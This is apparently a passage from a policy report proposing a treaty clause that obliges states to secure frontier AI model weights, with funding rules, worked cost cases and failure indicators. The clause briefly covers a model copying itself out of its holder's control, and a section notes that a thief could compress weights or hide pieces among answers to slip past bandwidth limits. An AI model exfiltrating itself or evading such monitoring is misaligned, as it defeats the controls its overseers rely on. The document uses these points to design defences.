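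In its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, suggests a global hub for AI assistance modelled on the UN Climate Technology Centre and Network. The hub would build skills, help countries acquire technology and coordinate technical advice. It could train a host state's inspectors, but someone else would have to pay the guards.

### Paying for the hazard

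The Clean Development Mechanism shows how payments can increase the danger they are meant to reduce. Under the Kyoto Protocol, it let industrialised countries buy credits for emission cuts in developing countries and count them towards their own caps. Some of the most profitable credits came from factories that produced HFC-23, a waste gas, while making the refrigerant HCFC-22.

A tonne of HFC-23 traps as much heat as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a factory that burned one tonne earned thousands of credits. River Resource Hub's *Kyoto's Carbon Offsetting Moves from Tragedy to Farce* puts the price of those credits at around $140,000, 70 times the cost of burning the gas. Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010) calculates that the credits could bring in five times as much profit as selling the refrigerant that the factories made,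 which produced HFC-23 as waste.

Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that the factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits than in periods when they could. Total refrigerant production also seemed to follow the credit rules more than demand. Some of the gas that buyers paid to destroy would probably never have existed without the payments.

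The scheme accepted only factories that had been running for several years, and it limited the waste gas that could earn credits to 3% of refrigerant output. These safeguards stopped anyone from building a new factory for the credits, but an existing factory below the limits could still raise its output or its waste. The mechanism's board suspended the method in 2010 after an official review (Carbon Market Watch, 2011). It later lowered the limit to 1%, and the European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013. The overall damage to the climate may have been modest, since the limits also left some real reductions without credit.

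The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol then required parties to destroy HFC-23 from these factories as far as practicable from 2020. In November 2026, the parties were still discussing why instruments detect more HFC-23 in the air than countries report. Replacing the payment with a duty removed the reward for making the gas, but someone also has to check that countries comply.

A state could similarly acquire weights to be paid for guarding them. In the five-site example, other states gain about $1.8 billion a year from bringing a weak site up to standard. If they paid the host a tenth of that for work that cost $100 million, the host would make $80 million a year and have a reason to train or buy a second model. The HFC-23 buyers made this mistake when they paid according to the harm avoided instead of the cost of avoiding it.

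Paying only the agreed cost removes most of the profit, but a government still gains trained staff and a secure data centre at someone else's expense. A cut-off date, like the Multilateral Fund's, would help by limiting automatic aid to models that a state already held when negotiations began. A state could still get aid for a later model, but it would have to show the fund why it needed its own copy.

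A cut-off date would not stop a state from making an old model more dangerous. If the treaty paid more for guarding models in a higher category, a ministry could train its model further until it reached that category, much as a refrigerant factory could raise its waste. The fund should base its payment on the model's category at the cut-off date and leave the state to pay any added security costs it causes.

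The rule about the cheapest effective option could even remove the need to guard weights in the poorer state. The Multilateral Fund pays a foam factory to make foam without CFCs, rather than to store CFCs safely. Similarly, a weight fund could ask what the ministry uses its model for, and pay for the same service from a secure site abroad if that costs less. For most uses it would. But the ministry would have to trust the foreign host, so the fund should let states make a case for keeping sensitive work at home.

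### Which comes first

Under a money-first clause, the full standard binds a poorer state only once the fund has paid. The poorer state would like this because nobody could blame it for missing a standard that others had promised to pay for. It has good reason to worry that the money won't come, since the health regulations set a deadline without assured funds and the climate money came late. Payers might also like that they would be funding specific work at specific sites, could start with the most dangerous model, and would owe nothing for projects they had not approved. But they would bear most of the loss from any theft during the negotiations, and a government in no hurry could keep rejecting offers as inadequate.

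A duty-first clause binds every holder when the treaty takes effect and makes help a separate promise. For payers, this is the cheapest arrangement and the easiest to enforce. A late budget vote in a donor's parliament would not give anyone a legal right to leave weights exposed. Poorer states would benefit more than one might expect, since most of them hold no covered weights and would be protected from their neighbours' carelessness at no cost. A poor state that does hold such weights could also gain if the treaty fixed a sum for each year of verified compliance, because the fund would then owe the payment as a debt rather than give it as a favour.

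A poor ministry needs the money before it can hire guards. If the promise of help were as vague as the one in the health regulations, the ministry could end up in breach of its duty, and a government that expected to be punished for admitting a weakness would be slow to ask for help.

The drafters could instead bar weights from a site until inspectors have approved it and the fund holds the money for the whole period. A ministry that already had a copy would keep it encrypted, with the key stored elsewhere, until the site passed inspection. If the money ran out later, the ministry would have to stop using the model and lock the weights the same way again. The state would be excused from finishing its site if the money was missing, but it would still have to keep the weights safe.

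Payers benefit because no dispute about money leaves a model exposed, and a host cannot use a badly guarded copy to demand a higher price. The poorer state would never have to finance the standard alone, and a donor's late payment would not put it in breach. It could also pay for the site itself if it didn't want to wait.

But this arrangement takes away the poorer state's leverage. An empty site threatens nobody, so the payers lose most of their self-interest in funding it once the weights are sealed. Donors who preferred to keep advanced models out of a country could do so by never agreeing on the bill, which would be a new form of the gatekeeping Pakistan complains about. Donors can easily let a fund run down without formally refusing to pay. Down To Earth's *Bonn climate conference 2026* (2026) cites speakers who said that three UN climate funds had not been replenished by June 2026.

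The treaty would therefore have to make delay expensive for the payers. It could give the fund six months to decide on an application and require the payers to provide the same service, free of charge, from a secure site abroad until the money arrived. Hosting the service abroad would probably cost less than a full set of guards, so the payers might be content to provide it indefinitely. The poorer state could at least use a model while it waited, and a state that distrusted foreign hosts could press for a deadline for the fund to pay for a site at home.

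## Writing the clause and judging it on three cases

The sample clause below has six paragraphs, each followed by the reasons for its wording. Square brackets mark figures that negotiators would have to settle. "The Agency" is the treaty's inspection body, and "the Fund" pays for security at qualifying sites.

### The sample clause

> 1. This Article applies to the weights of every model that reaches a capability threshold in Annex A ("covered weights"), whoever holds them. It stops applying to a model when every holder has securely deleted its copies, or when the Agency finds that published models match the capabilities for which Annex A covers that model.

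A model's danger depends on what it can do, which is unknown until someone tests it. Training computation is easier to measure. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes a draft treaty to halt the most advanced AI development. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. But the researchers acknowledge that models trained with the same amount of computation become more capable as methods improve, so a fixed limit would allow increasingly dangerous models each year. Annex A could use computation to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which are covered.

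European Union law already has a similar duty. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to protect them from theft, and the accompanying code of practice addresses copying that happens before the provider publishes the model or securely deletes it. In practice, the duty in the sample clause also ends when a model is published, because a published model with the same abilities then exists, so the treaty would need its separate rule on publishing.

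> 2. Each Party shall ensure that every holder on its territory, including its own public bodies, protects covered weights from unauthorised copying, by any person or by the model itself, to the security level that Annex B sets for the model's category. Until [date], a holder may instead match the protection that the model's developer gives its own copies, but shall not go below SL3.

Paragraph 2 leaves out any phrase like "in accordance with its capacities" because such a phrase would turn one standard into many. The words "by the model itself" come from the European code, which also covers a model that copies itself out of its provider's control.

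Somebody still has to write Annex B. According to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, there was no security standard specifically for AI data centres. Negotiators could start from the threat analysis and basic recommendations in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a July 2026 draft by NIST, the American standards agency.

The temporary rule exists because the developers are behind too. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, an expert estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few might be starting on SL4. Others seemed much weaker, so the rule needs a minimum of SL3 to stop a ministry from copying the worst of them. Inspectors would have to rate the developer first so that the ministry knows what standard to match.

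> 3. No Party shall allow anyone to bring covered weights onto its territory, or to run them there, until the Agency has inspected the site and confirmed that it meets paragraph 2. No Party shall allow a developer under its jurisdiction to send covered weights to a site that the Agency has not confirmed. A holder whose existing site does not meet paragraph 2 shall encrypt the weights, deposit the key with the Agency and delete all other copies.

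IAPS found that building in security from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. Thiergart and colleagues warn that nobody can retrofit SL5 protection at short notice. A state that admitted the weights before building the security would therefore probably pay more for weaker protection.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a model's weights in a few places whose security another party can verify. The aim is to monitor how people use the model, but fewer sites would also mean fewer inspections.

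The second sentence covers sites in states that never join the treaty, but not models that local developers train there. Controls on chips might help with those. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would be modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and build on existing export controls.

> 4. A Party that lacks a regulator, a register of sites or a means of vetting staff may submit a plan that names what is missing and gives a date for each item. The Agency shall approve or amend the plan within [90] days. Paragraphs 2 and 3 apply in the meantime, and the Agency shall supervise any site that the Party cannot yet supervise.

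This adapts the flexibility in the Paris reporting rules, but the Agency approves the dates. Each item needs its own date because some take much longer than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says coordinated effort could deliver some security improvements fairly quickly, while securing buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years. Inspectors would also have nothing to check until 2031 if a plan promised only "full compliance by 2031".

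> 5. (a) A commercial holder and the company that supplied it with the model shall pay for protecting covered weights. (b) For any other holder that lacks the means, the Fund shall pay the agreed extra cost of meeting paragraph 2. (c) The Parties in Annex C shall finance the Fund in proportion to the number of covered models that developers under their jurisdiction have trained. (d) The Fund shall decide each application within [six] months. From the date of the application until the site opens, the Annex C Parties shall give the applicant free use of an equivalent model from sites in at least two States.

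Paragraph 5 assigns costs by what each party does rather than by national income. This approach has some political support. The French-led *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* of November 2026 (Government.nl, 2026) affirms responsibility for all actors "based on their role". Its signatories include Sierra Leone, one of the world's poorest countries, and nine companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. However, it contains no specific commitment on stolen weights and no promise of money.

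If American developers have trained 12 covered models, Chinese developers six and French developers two, the United States would pay 60% of the Fund's bill, China 30% and France 10%. The list of payers would change automatically as countries entered or left the frontier. But each payer could reduce its share by arguing that its models fall below the threshold, which the same governments would help set.

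> 6. A Party with [three] sites or fewer may report every two years instead of every year, and may submit the Agency's inspection reports in place of its own assessment. Every Party shall report the arrival of covered weights, and any theft or suspected theft, within [72] hours.

The European code similarly separates security from reporting. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), one group of measures covers security and another covers the reports that companies send to the EU's AI Office, including an update at least every six months for their most capable models. A treaty could relax its reporting rules without changing its security rules.

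Reports of theft are different because they warn everyone else. According to IAPS, OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. A small ministry might make the same judgement with less evidence.

### A university below the threshold

One case is a low-income state whose university trains a speech model for local languages on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the university would reach 10²² operations in about two weeks and 10²⁴ in four years.

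A lighter duty for poor states would not help this university, because it has no covered weights to guard. A uniform duty without funding would not harm it either, if capability triggered the duty. A badly drafted trigger, such as "AI models" or "data centres", could harm it. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* multiplies the price of servers by 0.24 to get a yearly cost, which gives $120,000 a year for the university's chips. Ten security staff at $50,000 each would cost about four times as much, and the university would probably give up the project.

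Under the sample clause, the university would not have to deal with the Agency unless its training run passed the limit for testing. Munga (2026) writes in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that African developers treat the choice of model as a practical matter of affordability, access and agency. Compulsory paperwork for every small model would reduce all three.

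A harder case arises if the university downloads a published model, such as DeepSeek-R1, and trains it for another week on virology papers. The university would use very little computation, but the resulting model might be dangerous. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1's original training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. If those operations also counted, the rule would cover this case, but it would also cover every student project that adapts a large published model. A better rule might require a test only when the extra training concerns a listed field, such as virology or hacking.

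The Agency should pay for the test, or universities would have a reason to avoid it. If the model turned out to be covered, the university would have to encrypt it and apply to the Fund. The researchers could use an equivalent model abroad while they waited, though it might lack whatever they had added to theirs.

### A ministry that wants its own frontier model

The second state is a lower-middle-income country with a $100 billion economy and government revenue of $20 billion a year. Its government wants a copy of a frontier model on its own machines.

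Few cost estimates have been published. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities for the United States would need "tens of billions" of dollars. Epoch AI converts building costs to a yearly figure by multiplying them by 0.13. At that rate, a $20 billion facility would cost $2.6 billion a year, or 13% of this government's revenue.

The ministry wants to run a model rather than train one, which needs a much smaller site. Nevo recommends small pilot sites of this kind as a first step. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), engineers can already build SL5 sites for running finished models using proven technology, including data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. The tradeoff is limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Nobody appears to have published a cost for such a site, so the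 budget below relies on assumptions except for the chip price and Epoch AI's two multipliers.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 H100 chips | $32 million × 0.24 | $7.7 million |
| Secure building and its equipment | $300 million × 0.13 | $39 million |
| Security staff | 250 people at $200,000 | $50 million |
| Inspections and mock attacks | Flat sum | $10 million |

Security alone comes to $99 million a year, or 0.5% of government revenue. This is close to the $100 million used in earlier examples, but it doesn't confirm that figure, because different guesses would give a different total. If the building cost $1 billion, for example, security would cost $190 million a year. Epoch AI's multipliers are for a typical American data centre, and a government that borrows at higher interest rates would pay more.

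The yearly figure doesn't show how much money the ministry needs at the start. The building costs $300 million before any weights arrive, and two years of staff and inspections cost another $120 million, so the Fund would have to set aside $420 million for the first model. The next model could use the same building, so two more years would cost about $120 million plus repairs.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave the rooms that hold the weights. A small site has an advantage here because it may need only a slow connection. At one megabit a second, a one-terabyte model would take 93 days to leave the building, while the same connection could carry several hundred written answers at once, which might be enough for a ministry. A thief could compress the file or hide pieces of it among the answers, so the site would still need people watching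 the connection.

A lighter duty would let the ministry hold the model at SL3 and save perhaps $70 million a year, but it would not oblige anyone to supply the model. A developer that feared losing its most valuable product would probably refuse to send it to a weaker site, and its government might forbid the transfer. The lighter duty would mainly help a ministry that trained its own model or had a careless supplier, and theft is most likely in those cases.

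Under a uniform duty without funding, the ministry would have to find $420 million or do without a site. It might also open an inadequate one and hope that nobody checked.

Under the sample clause, the ministry would use an equivalent model from abroad while the Fund considered its application. If building took three years, the model the ministry first wanted would probably no longer need protection when the site opened, so the application should be for a site that can hold any model in a given category. The ministry would still have to persuade the Fund that a site abroad could not do the job. According to the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026), heavily indebted governments have limited room for costly AI industrial policies, so a ministry that took the foreign service and spent its own money elsewhere might well be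 better off.

### A rich company in a poor state's data centre

In the third case, a foreign company with $50 billion in yearly revenue runs a covered model in a country whose economy produces $20 billion a year. The company serves customers across the region.

As in seabed mining, a lighter duty based on the host country's income would mostly benefit the company, which might save $70 million a year while people there and in neighbouring countries faced the extra risk.

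A uniform duty without funding works better here than in the ministry's case, because $99 million is only 0.2% of the company's revenue. The weak point is enforcement by the host government. A regulator with five inspectors may struggle to assess the company's defences, and the minister may hesitate to close a site that provides jobs and tax revenue.

The sample clause deals with this by requiring the Agency to send inspectors when the host has none and the company to pay for protection. Negotiators could add inspection fees to paragraph 5(a) so that the Fund does not subsidise a rich operator. Paragraph 5(a) also names the supplier of the model, because a developer could otherwise license the weights to a small local firm that could not afford to guard them.

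Money cannot solve every security problem at this site. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on March 1. Iranian state media claimed that one target was a site in Bahrain, which is not a poor country. Such an attack is more likely to destroy a copy of the weights than to lead to its theft, but broken walls and the arrival of repair crews could make theft easier. Annex B could require the site to erase its decryption keys automatically if the alarms or the power fail.

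The host's own security service is another risk. Ideally, chips would keep the weights encrypted so that nobody, including the building's owner, could read them. Thiergart and colleagues report that memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on the computer's main processor, and that commercial designs do not try to resist physical attack. *AI Security Priorities* says stronger hardware protection could one day allow models to run in highly sensitive settings. Until then, inspectors may have to reject a site even though the company has spent all it could.

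The commercial site is also harder to protect than the ministry's because it serves more people. At 100 megabits a second, its connection could carry tens of thousands of answers at once, but someone could also use it to copy out a one-terabyte weight file in about 22 hours. The company would therefore need more monitoring than the ministry, even though both held the same model.

### Signs that the clause is failing

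Each kind of failure would show up in records that the Agency or the Fund would keep anyway. The figures in the last column are suggestions.

| Failure | Where to look | When to call a review |
|---|---|---|
| Help never arrives | Dates of the Fund's decisions and payments | A quarter of applications are undecided after six months |
| Inspectors issue certificates without inspecting | Date of the last visit to each site, and results of mock attacks | Any site goes a year without a visit, or no site ever fails |
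| Operators move to lenient hosts | Where copies are, compared with where customers live | Copies gather in states that have few customers and new regulators |
| "Not yet" becomes permanent exclusion | Dates of applications and confirmations, by national income | No poorer state has a confirmed site after five years |

The Agency should publish only totals from these records, since a list of sites with failed tests would help thieves.

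Mock attacks are the best way to check certificates. Nevo recommends quarterly exercises, led by American agencies including the CIA, that use the methods of the most capable foreign intelligence services. Few poorer states would invite the CIA to test their defences, so the Agency would need its own team or a mixed team that the host could accept.

Inspectors need many tests to judge a site's security. If each attempt on a weak site had a 20% chance of success, 20 attempts in a row would fail only about 1% of the time, so 20 clean tests would be good evidence that the site was more secure than that. If the chance were 10%, 20 attempts in a row would fail about 12% of the time, so inspectors could easily miss the problem. At four tests a year, it would take five years to reach 20 tests at one site. The Agency would get an answer sooner by combining results from all certified sites, though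 the average could hide one bad site among nine good ones.

If every site had to meet the same security level, operators would gain little from choosing a lenient host, but they might still look for lenient inspectors. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Brazil and South Africa make access to their combined markets conditional on safety tests and independent audits. The same countries could refuse AI services from sites not confirmed to meet the required level, which would put pressure on operators whatever the host did.

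The SL5 draft is version 0.1, and Thiergart and colleagues expect significant changes. If the standard rose every year, a ministry that took three years to build its site would fail its first inspection and have to start again. It could be excluded permanently even if nobody intended that. The Agency could avoid this by fixing the building requirements when it approves a design and changing them only when someone discovers a new kind of attack. It should apply any such change to every site, including those in California.

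### The objection that the clause denies poorer states the technology

Poorer states could argue that the clause formally treats everyone equally but keeps the best models in rich countries. Companies in rich states would own most of the sites that pass first, and everyone else would have to rent access from them.

Events in 2026 strengthened this argument. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, recounts that Anthropic had given governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos, its most advanced model. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign access. According to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models*, Anthropic had only hours to comply, and Indian companies lost access days after gaining it. The order lasted from June 12 to June 30. Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted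 & then restored Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement.

Restrictions can also send demand elsewhere. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting published models without offering alternatives favours poorly governed AI, makes the Global South more dependent on concentrated infrastructure, and moves users to less transparent suppliers. The paper is about published weights, not stolen ones, but a poorer state that could not get a secret model might also turn to another supplier. Stan (2026), in *China pitches free AI for the developing world*, reports that in June China offered free AI to the developing world while the G7 discussed "trusted partner" access to American models. If the treaty left China out, Chinese developers could send covered weights to weak sites without breaking it.

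The best reply is that the clause restricts little beyond who may hold a few dangerous models. A state could still train smaller models, download published ones and use the restricted ones remotely. The Center for Global Development thinks poorer countries can adopt AI through better governance and conditions that let businesses use it productively, neither of which requires secret weights. The restriction also protects other poor states from the effects of a theft in a neighboring country.

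This reply is convincing only if the remote service is reliable. Paragraph 5(d) requires sites in two states, so an order like the one in June would not cut off all service, as long as the second state had its own supplier. But Winter-Levy describes a possible future in which progress is fast, one country has far better models than any other, and its government restricts them. The second supplier would then have nothing equivalent to offer, so the guarantee would be weakest when poorer states most needed it.

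The clause therefore needs a penalty for switching off the service:

> 7. An Annex C Party shall give [60] days' notice before it restricts service under paragraph 5(d), unless the Agency confirms an emergency. If the restriction lasts more than [30] days, that Party shall pay the full cost of a site that meets paragraph 2 in the applicant's territory, and shall not vote on Annexes A and B until it restores the service.

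Paragraph 7 would keep the weights protected, because the applicant would get a secure site sooner rather than permission to use a weak one. The United States would probably resist paragraph 7, since it has kept the power to reimpose a licence requirement. It might accept the notice period more readily than the payment. If it refused both, poorer states would have good reason to reject paragraph 3, since they would be giving up their own copies for a service that the United States could end within hours.
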